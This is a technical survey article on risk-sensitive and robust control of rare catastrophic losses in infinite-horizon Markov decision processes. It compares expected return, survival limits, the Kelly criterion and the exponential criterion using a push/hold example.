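# Risk-sensitive and robust control of rare catastrophic losses over infinite horizons

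## Rare losses, repeated choices and unlimited time

Risk-sensitive and robust control overlaps with decision theory, operations research and control engineering. It studies how agents, such as reservoir operators, investment funds or robots, make repeated choices under uncertainty when the average result is not all that matters. Risk-sensitive methods change how the agent ranks gambles by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Robust methods account for the possibility that the agent's model of the world is wrong. The two approaches have different origins but share much of their mathematics.

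Risk-sensitive and robust control matter most where the agent faces a catastrophe, meaning an outcome whose loss is very large compared with ordinary gains. An agent with no fixed end date that keeps accepting the same small chance of catastrophe will eventually suffer one, even though that chance may look negligible in a single decision.

### Markov decision processes

Most of the theory uses one model, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each date the world is in some state x. The agent picks an action a available in that state and collects a reward r(x, a). The world then moves to a new state y with probability q(y | x, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

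*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) uses a city's stormwater network as an example. The state could be the water level in the tanks, the actions are valve settings, and rain is the source of randomness. The Markov assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because the modeller can include any relevant part of the past in the state, such as how wet the ground already is.

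A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in general the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markovian policy uses only the current state and the date, while a stationary policy uses only the current state. Stationary policies are short to write down, easy to search through and often good enough. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, state the standard result: under mild technical conditions, an agent that discounts the future and ranks policies by expected return alone (a risk-neutral agent) can do no better than the best stationary policy. This result does not hold for every cautious criterion, because under some of them the best action depends on how much the agent has already won or lost.

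### Adding up rewards without an end date

If the agent stops at a known date, its return is the sum of its rewards. Without such a date, the sum may be infinite, and then it can't be used to compare policies. Researchers avoid this problem in three ways. Here r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards in successive periods, and E is the expected value.

The discounted sum gives later rewards less weight:

E[r₀ + β r₁ + β² r₂ + …], with a discount factor β below 1.

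As long as single rewards stay within bounds, this sum is finite. A reward of 1 in every period for ever comes to 1/(1 − β), which is 100 when β = 0.99. The discounted sum is also the easiest of the three to optimise. The best achievable value V(x) from each state satisfies the Bellman equation, which carries the name of Richard Bellman, who formulated the theory in the 1950s:

V(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + β Σ q(y | x, a) V(y) }, where the sum runs over the next states y.

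In words, the optimal value of a state is the best available combination of today's reward and the discounted value of the next state. One way to solve the equation is to start from any guess for V, substitute it into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess and repeat. Because β is below 1, each round shrinks the error, and the guesses converge to the true value. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives an optimal stationary policy.

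The total reward until the process ends uses no discounting:

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)], where T is the random period in which the process stops.

This criterion suits tasks that end, such as reaching a target. Whether the total is finite depends on both the policy and the environment. If one agent can keep earning rewards forever and another earns twice as much, both totals are infinite, so the criterion ranks them equally.

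The long-run average looks at income per period:

the limit, as n grows, of (1/n) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(n−1)].

When the averages don't converge, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use the lowest level to which they keep returning. The long-run average is finite whenever rewards are bounded, and it needs no discount factor. However, it is unaffected by rewards in any finite stretch of time. An agent that loses a million in its first year and earns 1 per period ever after has a long-run average of 1. The long-run average is still related to the discounted sum. Under suitable conditions, the best discounted value multiplied by (1 − β) approaches the best long-run average as β approaches 1.

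### The running example

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in every period. "Hold" is safe and earns 1. "Push" earns 2, but with probability 1 in 10,000 it also causes an accident with a loss of 1,000. Outcomes in different periods are independent.

| Action | Reward without an accident | Chance of an accident | Reward with an accident | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | none | – | 1 |
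| Push | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | −998 | 1.9 |

The mean reward of pushing is 2 − 1,000 × 0.0001 = 1.9. The hazard p is the probability of catastrophe in one period, given that none has happened before. It is 0.0001 for an agent that pushes and zero for one that holds.

The example has two versions. In the recoverable version, the agent loses 1,000 in an accident and then continues working as before. This MDP has a single state. In the terminal version, the agent also loses 1,000 but earns nothing afterwards, so the MDP needs a second state, "ended", which gives zero reward and which the agent cannot leave. The agent has a choice only while it is working, so the only deterministic stationary policies are to always hold and to always push. Policies can also be non-stationary. "Push 1,000 times, then hold for ever" is Markovian but not stationary, because it depends on the date. "Push until the first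 accident, then hold" depends on the history.

In the recoverable version, expected return favours pushing. The long-run average is 1.9 against 1, and with β = 0.99 the discounted sums are 190 and 100. The undiscounted total is infinite either way. In the terminal version, the long-run average and the discounted sum rank the choices differently. An agent that always pushes eventually loses its income for good, so its long-run average is zero, but its discounted sum falls only from 190 to about 188.

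### Size, uncertainty and repetition

Three separate things make such a choice hard. They are worth keeping apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One is the size of the loss. A risk-neutral agent compares gambles only by their means, so in the recoverable version it is indifferent between pushing and a machine that pays exactly 1.9 every time. It would be equally content with a loss of 10 million that happens once in 100 million pushes, since the mean is again 1.9. Most people choose differently. In an example from Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, most people prefer a sure payment of 50 to a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05, although the means are equal. Looking only at the probability of an accident does not solve the problem, because that probability contains no information about severity. Wang and Chapman point out that for some systems the harmful event is inevitable,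 and the useful question is how to make it less severe. An accident is also inevitable for an agent that pushes forever in the recoverable version.

The assumed hazard may also be wrong. If the true hazard is 1 in 1,000, ten times the assumed figure, pushing and holding have the same mean reward, and above that pushing has the lower mean reward. It takes a lot of experience to tell these hazards apart. An agent that pushes 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no accident if the hazard is 1 in 10,000, and about a 37% chance if it is 1 in 1,000. An accident-free record is therefore only about two and a half times as likely under the assumed hazard as under the one at which pushing has no advantage. However averse an agent is to large losses, it can still choose wrongly if it badly underestimates their probability.

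The chance of at least one accident in n pushes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises from 0.01% for a single push to 9.5% for 1,000 pushes, about 63% for 10,000 and 99.995% for 100,000. At 10,000 pushes the expected number of accidents is exactly 1, but some runs have two or three and about 37% have none. An agent that pushes can keep the chance of an accident from approaching 100% only by changing its behaviour over time. If it pushes 1,000 times and then holds for ever, it has about a 90% chance of never having an accident.

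The effect of repetition depends on whether the agent can recover from an accident. In the recoverable version, holding for 10,000 periods earns 10,000, while pushing earns 20,000 less 1,000 for each accident. An agent that always pushes falls behind only if it has eleven or more accidents, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100 million. Repetition helps this agent because gains and losses average out. In the terminal version, the first accident ends the run before they can, and the probability of surviving n pushes, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks towards zero as n grows. Much intuition about risk comes from the recoverable case, where a favourable bet becomes safer the more often one takes it, so it is a bad guide to the terminal case.

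Wang and Chapman sort the responses into three overlapping paradigms. Risk-neutral methods use the average outcome, and worst-case methods use the most harmful outcome within stated bounds. Risk-averse methods lie in between and take account of both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is. In the example, worst-case planning applied to single accidents assumes that every push ends in disaster, so the agent always holds, even if the hazard is one in a trillion. Wang and Chapman consider worst-case planning suitable where the designer knows the bounds with some confidence, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. Always holding looks too cautious in the recoverable version, where it gives up almost half the available income for ever, but it is much easier to defend in the terminal version.

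### Where the subject comes from

The field took its name from *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, by Ronald Howard and James Matheson (1972). Their agent maximises a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that it values as highly as a given gamble, instead of the mean. They computed the certainty equivalent with an exponential function, which makes one large loss weigh more than many small ones with the same sum. They solved processes of limited duration by working backwards from the last period, and those of unlimited duration by policy iteration, which starts with a stationary policy, works out its value, improves it wherever another action does better, and repeats. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, applied exponential criteria to the linear systems that control engineers use. He found that the resulting controllers were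 the same as those from certain games without randomness. Biswas and Borkar (2023), in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, describe the adversarial kind of game, in which one player steers the system while the other picks disturbances to make it perform badly.

Control engineers, meanwhile, were having trouble with inaccurate models. Their leading design method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, minimises an expected cost assuming that the model of the system is correct. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, date the crisis to 1975. In one study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. The submarine study was classified, and this account rests partly on the recollection of Safonov, who took part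 in the events. Firmer evidence came in 1978, when John Doyle showed with a simple counterexample that an LQG controller can have almost no tolerance for error in its model. In 1981 George Zames introduced H-infinity control, which limits the largest factor by which a system can amplify a disturbance into an error. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, contrasts this worst-case measure with the older one, the variance of the output under random noise. Peter Whittle developed risk-sensitive control through the 1980s, and at the end of the decade Keith Glover and Doyle connected it to H-infinity control, linking aversion to risk with protection against a wrong model.

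In the 2000s, operations researchers extended the concern about wrong models to MDPs. In a robust MDP, the agent specifies a set of transition probabilities it considers possible and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. Around the same time, other researchers developed the modern form of averages over the worst outcomes, which became a popular alternative to the exponential function.

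A reinforcement learning agent starts without the transition probabilities and has to work out good actions from experience. According to Wang and Chapman, Matthias Heger brought several measures of risk to machine learning in 1994, a learning algorithm for the exponential criterion followed in 2002, and Javier García and Fernando Fernández surveyed work on safety in reinforcement learning in 2015. A learning agent can measure the hazard of pushing by experience only if it pushes, a problem that Howard and Matheson's planner did not have because it was given all the probabilities.

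## What expected return and survival probability say about catastrophe

An agent with no aversion to risk may still refuse to push in the terminal version of the example. In an accident, it would lose all its later income as well as the immediate 1,000, so the total loss grows with the weight it gives to the future.

### Patience

With discount factor β, always holding is worth 1/(1 − β). An agent that always pushes earns 1.9 on average in each period it starts in work, and is still working in the next period with probability 1 − p. The value W of always pushing satisfies W = 1.9 + β(1 − p)W, so W = 1.9/(1 − β(1 − p)).

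| β | Always hold | Always push (p = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 188 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,727 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 17,273 |

Compared with holding, a push earns 0.9 more on average today but destroys all later income with probability p. The two effects balance when that income is worth about 9,000, nine times the accident's direct loss. Holding is better when 1 − β is below about 0.00011. If a period is a day, this threshold is a discount rate of about 4% a year, so a risk-neutral agent pushes if it discounts at 5% a year and holds if it discounts at 3%.

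The discount factor β can also represent a danger outside the agent's control. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that discounting by β gives the same expected return as not discounting when an outside event ends the process with probability 1 − β in each period. On this reading, the agent holds only if the outside chance of ending is below about 1.1 times the hazard of pushing, because an agent that expects to stop soon anyway has little future return to protect. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a fixed factor may misrepresent endings that depend on the agent's actions. The hazard of pushing depends on the agent's actions, so it belongs in the transition probabilities and not in β.

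Always holding is "Blackwell-optimal" here, meaning it is the best policy for every discount factor close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, and *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) restates the result. His theorem does not give the threshold. In the example, the discount rate below which holding is best is roughly proportional to the hazard. At a hazard of 1 in 100,000, the agent holds only if it discounts at less than about 0.4% a year. An agent that doesn't know the hazard to within a factor of ten therefore doesn't know how low its discount rate must be for holding to be best.

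Under the long-run average, there is no such threshold, and the agent always holds, even if the hazard is one in a billion and pushing pays almost twice as much. Always pushing scores zero at any positive hazard, and pushing n times before holding forever scores (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of surviving those pushes. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) proves that, in tasks with a goal, the probability of never reaching the goal similarly equals the long-run average of a cost of 1 for each period spent away from it.

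The long-run average cannot rank policies when no action is safe. Suppose two machines each earn 1 per period until they break down for good, one with a hazard of one in a billion per period and the other with a hazard of one in ten. Their expected total earnings are a billion and 10, yet both have a long-run average of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher give an expansion in which, for β near 1, the discounted value of a policy is roughly its average divided by (1 − β), plus a fixed term for its earnings above or below that average. The machines differ only in the fixed term, which the long-run average omits. For always pushing, the fixed term is 1.9/p = 19,000, while the value of always holding grows without limit as β approaches 1.

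### Caution and gambling near ruin

The agent in the running example is always equally close to disaster. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, a preprint, studies a risk-neutral agent whose danger depends on its current position. The state S is a whole number, and the process ends in catastrophe if S reaches 0 or less. The safe action changes S by a fixed amount s. The risky action adds g with probability w and otherwise subtracts l. Each period's reward is the change in S, and the Bellman equation is

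V(S) = max { s + βV(S + s), w[g + βV(S + g)] + (1 − w)[−l + βV(S − l)] },

with V fixed at some value of zero or less once catastrophe has struck. Chen solved this equation numerically for 495 combinations of parameters. They include 343 "growth" settings, in which both actions raise S on average and the risky one raises it faster, and 69 "decline" settings, in which both lower S on average and the risky one lowers it faster.

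In the growth case, the agent plays safe near ruin. In Chen's main example, the safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for a mean gain of 5.1. With β = 0.95, the agent still chooses the safe action in the 30 states nearest to catastrophe, where a single loss would be fatal, and the risky action everywhere else. Each safe step brings the agent closer to the region where it can survive a loss from the risky action, so V rises increasingly steeply up to the edge of that region and flattens out beyond it.

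The pattern reverses in the decline settings. In one of them, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for a mean loss of 18. The agent plays safe far from catastrophe but gambles in the 16 states nearest to it. Catastrophe is certain under every policy here, and in those states the safe action would cause it in the next period, so only a win on the risky action can postpone it. Postponing it helps because discounting gives later losses less weight. The agent gambled in the states nearest to catastrophe in all 69 decline settings. Adding a large penalty for catastrophe, such as the 100,000 used in this example, therefore doesn't guarantee caution.

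Chen compares these results with prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose between gambles. In experiments, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, and losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains. As a counterpart to that last figure, Chen defines loss sensitivity as the fall in V after a loss divided by the rise in V after a win:

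λ(S) = [V(S) − V(S − l)] / [V(S + g) − V(S)].

In growth settings, this ratio settles at a constant far from ruin. There the agent always takes the risky action, so the gap u(S) between V(S) and the value it would have without any danger satisfies u(S) = β[w u(S + g) + (1 − w) u(S − l)]. The gap shrinks by a constant factor z for every g units of distance from ruin. With r = l/g, substituting this pattern gives

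λ = (z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z), where z lies between 0 and 1 and solves β[wz + (1 − w)z^(−r)] = 1.

The formula matched the numerical results for all 343 growth settings with a median error of 0.14%. It gives about 2.23 for the main example. Even when wins and losses are equally large, λ is 2.14 at w = 0.65 and β = 0.95. In each of 48 further cases, the boundary contributed more than payoff asymmetry to the excess of λ over 1.

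Far from ruin, the agent takes the risky action every time, even when λ is above 2. V is almost flat there, because more distance from an already remote danger adds little, so both differences in the ratio shrink towards zero. The value of catastrophe does not appear in the formula, and varying it in the computations left λ unchanged. The formula therefore describes how quickly the boundary's influence fades with distance, not how severe a catastrophe is.

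Chen also tested whether an agent could learn this behaviour without knowing the probabilities. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every state and action and corrects them after each step. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact values in a growth setting and 1.00 in a decline setting. This took 500,000 simulated runs, each beginning in a random state and ending if the agent was ruined. The agent could therefore find the boundary by crossing it repeatedly, which is impossible where catastrophe is truly terminal. The model has only one dimension, two actions and one boundary, but the pattern persisted when Chen added random noise to the transitions of up to half the size of a loss, and λ changed by less than 10%. Chen claims only that an absorbing catastrophe is sufficient for such behaviour, and does not offer it as an explanation of human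 loss aversion.

### Survival as a goal

Instead of earning as much as possible, an agent could aim to survive. If the hazard in period k is h_k, the chance of surviving n periods is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_n).

The logarithm of 1 − h is close to −h when h is small, so the logarithm of the product is roughly minus the sum of the hazards. As n grows, the product approaches a positive limit exactly when that sum is finite, provided no hazard equals 1. In the table, three agents each start with a hazard of 0.01.

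| Hazard in period k | Survival to 1,000 periods | Survival to 1,000,000 periods | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/k | 92.8% | 86.6% | 0 |
| 0.01/k² | 98.4% | 98.4% | about 0.984 |

If the hazard in period k is 0.01/k, disaster is certain eventually, but the agent has an even chance of surviving about 7 × 10²⁹ periods. The limit of the survival probability alone is thus a poor guide to how long an agent lasts. For example, one plan might have a 98% chance of immediate disaster and be perfectly safe afterwards, while another has a hazard of one in a billion in every period. An agent that cares only about surviving for ever must choose the first, because its limit is 2% and the other's is zero. But if each period is a day, the second plan gives an even chance of lasting about 1.9 million years. Unlike the limit, the rate at which the survival probability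 declines, which is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, distinguishes between constant hazards.

Economists have applied the same condition to the survival of civilisation. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a continuous-time model in which the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−H), where H is the total hazard over all future time. If technology stagnates at a level where the hazard is positive, this chance is zero, however small the hazard. They argue that growth can help because a richer society gives up less by spending on safety and has a more valuable future to protect. Under some conditions, the hazard then falls fast enough for H to be finite. They also show that the result is sensitive to how fast the hazard falls. If the hazard at time t is (1 + t)^k/(1 + t)², H is finite for k below 1 and infinite for k above 1. No data could show which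 case holds, because that depends on the hazard in the unlimited future. The calculation also leaves out natural disasters, for which they cite an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year. Any constant positive natural hazard would make the chance of surviving for ever zero again.

### Limits on the lifetime probability of disaster

A designer might let an agent maximise its return as long as its lifetime probability of disaster stays below a limit ε. This allows only policies whose hazards have a finite sum. With ε = 5%, the agent in the running example may push at most 512 times in its life. By contrast, a cap of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of disaster in each period lets the agent push for ever, which makes eventual disaster certain.

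*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) shows how to solve control problems that limit the lifetime probability of violating a constraint. The method adds a variable to the state that records whether a violation has already happened, and another that equals 1 only in the period of the first violation. The expected sum of the second variable over all periods is the lifetime probability of violation, so each period's probability of a first violation uses up part of the limit. A policy that satisfies the limit exists only if this probability shrinks quickly enough over time. Disturbances may still be unbounded, for instance if they grow weaker as the system approaches its target.

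They also point out that discounting applies to the costs and not to the limit, which can make the best policy vary over time. In the running example, β = 0.99 makes early income matter most, but a push uses the same share of the budget whenever it takes place. The agent therefore pushes 512 times at the start and then holds forever. If it survives and gets a new 5% budget, it pushes another 512 times. If the budget is renewed endlessly, its lifetime probability of disaster tends to 1 even though it stays within each budget, so a lifetime limit works only if the agent keeps track of the risks it has already taken.

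A system whose rules don't change over time can survive for ever only if it has somewhere completely safe to stay. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider systems with continuous dynamics in which disturbances come from a known, bounded range and can fall near any point in it. They prove that such a system has a positive chance of staying within a bounded safe region for ever, from at least one starting state, if and only if the region contains a "robust invariant set", which no disturbance in the range can push the system out of. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) gives an earlier result of the same kind. In the running example, holding keeps the agent completely safe. An agent that could choose only between hazards of one in a million and one in a billion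 would have no safe option, so it could not meet any limit below 100% on its lifetime probability of catastrophe.

Wu and colleagues also use this result in a practical method. They first compute a robust invariant set, which requires knowing the dynamics and the range of the disturbances but not their probabilities. They then use a finite sample of disturbances to certify that the system will probably reach the set without leaving the safe region first. Once inside, the system stays there as long as the disturbances remain within the assumed range, so covering the infinite horizon requires no more samples. A single disturbance outside that range can carry the system out of the set.

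### The argument for pricing the loss

Cordiano and colleagues solve their problem by setting a penalty for violations, finding the best policy under that penalty, and raising the penalty if the policy exceeds the limit. This suggests more generally that an agent may need no special measure of risk if it gives catastrophe the right penalty.

1. For any two gambles over entire histories, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and its preferences never run in circles.
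2. If it prefers gamble A to gamble B, it also prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions (independence).
3. If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
4. The agent's judgements about catastrophe include everything that makes catastrophe bad, and its probabilities are the best available.

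*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states the first three premises as the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. If the fourth premise also holds, that function already includes all the caution the agent ought to have, so a further penalty for risk would count the same harm twice.

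Continuity gives a way to find the unknown loss L from a single choice in the recoverable version. If the agent is indifferent between holding and pushing at a hazard of q, then 2 − qL = 1, so L = 1/q. By this argument, an agent that refuses to push at a hazard of 1 in 10,000 treats the accident as a loss of more than 10,000, and its designer should correct the value of L in the model.

Some critics reject the continuity axiom for the worst outcomes, holding that no ordinary gain could justify any chance of extinction. An agent with this preference must refuse any action that adds the slightest hazard, whatever the gain. If every action carries some hazard, the agent must minimise it and ignore everything else, which few people do. Other critics reject the independence axiom. Conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst outcomes, violates this axiom.

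One can accept all four premises and still object that return is not utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish that utility is a sum of rewards, and Bowling and colleagues need a further axiom to obtain that result. In the undiscounted case, suppose a rich future and a poor future are equally likely, and the agent must choose in advance which one will include a loss of 1,000. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent. Anyone who would rather lose the money in the rich future violates the axiom without being irrational.

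Defenders of expected utility can accept this and apply a curved utility function to the total return. The best action may then depend on past gains and losses, which the state must record, but some utility functions avoid this. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, prove that preferences that do not depend on the past lead to a utility in which each step adds a reward and multiplies the utility of the later steps by a factor. The utility 1 − exp(−θ × return), which underlies the exponential criterion, has this form. A first step with reward r adds 1 − exp(−θr) and multiplies the utility of the remaining steps by exp(−θr). So the argument supports maximising expected utility, but it supports maximising expected return only under the additional axiom.

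The agent may be uncertain about L, the loss from an accident. For a single choice, it can use the average of the values it considers possible. If L is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000, the average is 50,500. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is then about 5, far more than the extra income of 1. This answer is correct but fragile, because it depends almost entirely on the largest value considered.

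When the hazard rate is uncertain, its average is not enough to determine the chance of surviving repeated choices. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 1998 result by Peter Sozou. If the hazard rate is known to be k, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−kt). If the agent's beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance is 1/(1 + kt). For k = 0.01 and t = 1,000, these are about 0.005% and 9%. Long survival is more likely under uncertainty because the hazard may turn out to be low.

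This can reverse the decision in the terminal example. Suppose the hazard of pushing is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000, so its mean is still 1 in 10,000. If the hazard is zero, pushing forever is worth 2/(1 − β). Half of that equals the value of holding, and the case with the positive hazard adds a little more, so pushing now beats holding at every discount factor. A patient agent that used the mean hazard in the formula would hold instead. Expected utility can handle this if the agent uses its whole distribution of beliefs. But its choice then depends on the 50% chance it gave to a hazard of exactly zero, and no finite record of safe pushes can rule out a tiny hazard.

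An agent that cares only about avoiding ruin still maximises expected utility, with a utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for everything else. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Borrowing Constraints* describes an investor who spends a fixed proportion of her wealth and minimises the chance of being ruined before she dies. She invests exactly like someone who maximises a standard utility of consumption, with a discount rate equal to her death rate plus the proportion she spends.

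### The Kelly criterion

Investment and gambling are clear cases where return is not utility, because gains and losses multiply wealth instead of adding to it. In *Kelly Criterion*, Lototsky and Pollok (2020) trace the standard treatment to John Kelly, who asked at Bell Labs in 1956 how much of one's wealth to stake on each of a long series of favourable bets.

Take an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.55. A gambler who maximises expected wealth stakes everything each time. After 20 bets, the expected wealth is 6.7 times the starting amount, but the gambler is broke unless all 20 bets have won, which happens about once in 156,000 attempts. Kelly instead maximised the long-run rate of growth. For a stake of a fraction f of current wealth, the rate per bet is

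G(f) = 0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f).

G is highest at f = 0.1, where wealth grows by about 0.5% per bet in the long run. In general, as *On Kelly Betting* (2017) notes, the best stake on a coin that wins with probability 0.5 + ε is 2ε. When f is above about 0.2, G is negative and the gambler's wealth tends to zero, even though every bet is favourable. *On Pareto theory of circulation of elites* (2014) proves that every favourable game of this kind has a stake above which this happens.

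Maximising G is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so Kelly's rule is a form of expected utility. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) generalises this. For an agent that wants the fastest long-run growth, the right utility is the logarithm of wealth if wealth multiplies, and wealth itself if gains add up. The additive case fits the recoverable version of the running example, where the long-run average favours pushing.

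The Kelly rule treats catastrophes strangely. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly investor rejects any chance of losing everything, however small, which violates continuity. But rare losses just short of total hardly deter the same investor. Suppose holding increases wealth by 1% per period and pushing increases it by 2%, but pushing also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance per period of an accident that destroys most of the investor's wealth. Holding grows faster only if the accident leaves less than about 10⁻⁴³ of that wealth, because the extra growth from pushing multiplies wealth by about 10⁴³ over the 10,000 periods that typically separate two accidents. Accepting such losses makes sense if growth continues at the same rate for ever, from any level of wealth, and the investor does not mind being poor in the meantime.

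Even in ordinary betting, the full Kelly stake is risky. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) calls the assumptions behind its optimality considerably unrealistic, and *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes the strategy as rather aggressive. Many investors therefore stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. In the example, staking half the Kelly amount, or 5%, keeps about three quarters of the growth rate. It also protects against overestimating the chance of winning. If the true probability is 0.52, a gambler slowly loses everything by staking 10% but still gets richer by staking 5%.

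## The exponential criterion for total loss

Logarithmic utility suits wealth that multiplies. Where rewards add up, as in the running example, the standard cautious choice is exponential utility, 1 − exp(−θ × return), with a risk parameter θ above zero. The certainty equivalent c of a random return R is the sure amount with the same expected utility, so exp(−θc) = E[exp(−θR)], and therefore

c = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θR)].

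Under the exponential criterion, c approaches the mean of R as θ shrinks to zero and the worst possible value of R as θ grows. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz measure risk aversion by the ratio −u″/u′, which describes how sharply the utility function u bends at each level of return. For exponential utility this ratio equals θ everywhere, so even large past gains or losses don't change how an agent judges the next gamble.

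### The value of one push

For small θ, the criterion is close to a familiar rule. Expanding the exponential to second order gives E[exp(−θR)] ≈ 1 − θE[R] + θ²E[R²]/2. The logarithm of this is roughly −θE[R] + θ²Var(R)/2, so

c ≈ E[R] − (θ/2) Var(R).

For small θ, the exponential criterion is approximately the mean minus θ/2 times the variance. One push in the recoverable version has a mean of 1.9 and a variance of about 100, so the approximation is 1.9 − 50θ. The exact value is 2 − (1/θ) ln[1 + 0.0001(exp(1,000θ) − 1)].

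| θ | Exact certainty equivalent | Mean minus variance charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| 0.0036 | 1.0 | 1.72 |
| 0.005 | −0.9 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | −114 | 1.40 |

Holding is worth exactly 1 at every θ, so the agent pushes when θ is below 0.0036 and holds when it is above. The approximation gives a threshold of 0.018, which is five times too high. At θ = 0.018, the exact value of a push is −486.

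The approximation fails because it drops terms larger than the ones it keeps. For a loss L with a small probability p, the kth term of the expansion is roughly (p/θ)(θL)^k/k!, and these terms grow until k is about θL. At θ = 0.005, θL is 5. The variance term then subtracts 0.25 from the mean, less than a tenth of the total deduction, while the fourth and fifth terms subtract about 0.52 each.

*Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives an exact result that shows the same failure. The second derivative of ln E[exp(−θR)] with respect to θ is the variance of R under altered probabilities, which are obtained by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(−θR) and rescaling so that they sum to 1. One can also read these as the probabilities in a pessimistic model of the world. At θ = 0.005, the altered probability of an accident is 1.5% instead of 0.01%,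 and the variance is about 14,400. The approximation uses the variance at θ = 0, which is 100, for every θ.

The product p exp(θL) determines how the agent trades the probability of a loss against its size. For a risk-neutral agent, a hazard ten times smaller offsets a loss ten times larger. For a risk-sensitive agent with θ = 0.005, it offsets only about 460 extra units of loss, because exp(0.005 × 460) is about 10. A designer who estimates the loss from an accident at 1,000 when it is 1,460 therefore makes as serious a mistake as one who underestimates the hazard tenfold.

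### Breaking the criterion into steps

Suppose the agent learns Y in the first period, for example whether an accident has happened. Write c[R | Y] for the certainty equivalent of the return once Y is known. The exponential criterion has the tower property:

c[R] = c[ c[R | Y] ].

The agent can find the certainty equivalent of the return for each value of Y, then treat the results as the prizes of a new gamble, which has the same certainty equivalent as the original return. This holds because, by definition, exp(−θ c[R | Y]) = E[exp(−θR) | Y], and averaging both sides over Y gives E[exp(−θR)]. Adding a sure amount k to the return adds exactly k to its certainty equivalent.

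Few risk measures have the tower property. Petrik states in the lecture slides *Safe RL* (2023) that the exponential criterion is the only one that combines both properties with law invariance, meaning that two policies with the same distribution of returns get the same value. The mean and the worst case count here as limits of the exponential criterion, at θ = 0 and θ = ∞.

For independent pushes, the tower property implies that the certainty equivalent of n pushes is exactly n times that of one, so repetition never makes pushing more attractive. At θ = 0.005, the certainty equivalent of 10,000 pushes is about −9,300, compared with 10,000 for holding, although the chance that pushing yields a lower total than holding is only about 1 in 100 million. The low value comes almost entirely from runs with around 146 accidents, which have a probability of about 10⁻²⁵⁵ but are weighted by the very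 large factor exp(−θR). No evidence could support or refute a probability that small, and the calculation relies on accidents being exactly independent.

The tower property leads directly to a Bellman equation. Let r(x, a, y) be the reward when action a takes the process from state x to state y, so that an accident can affect the reward. Let V(x) be the best certainty equivalent of the total return from x. Then V(x) is the largest value, over the actions a, of the certainty equivalent of r(x, a, y) + V(y). With w(x) = −exp(−θV(x)), this becomes

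w(x) = max over a of Σ q(y | x, a) exp(−θ r(x, a, y)) w(y), with w = −1 once the process has ended.

The equation is "multiplicative" because each reward multiplies the value of the next state instead of adding to it. At θ = 0.005, an uneventful push multiplies that value by 0.99 and an accident multiplies it by about 147. The minus sign in w only ensures that larger is better. Past rewards do not appear because they would multiply every option by the same factor. The parameter θ is the same at every date, but it would change over time with discounting.

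### Dependence on the scale of rewards

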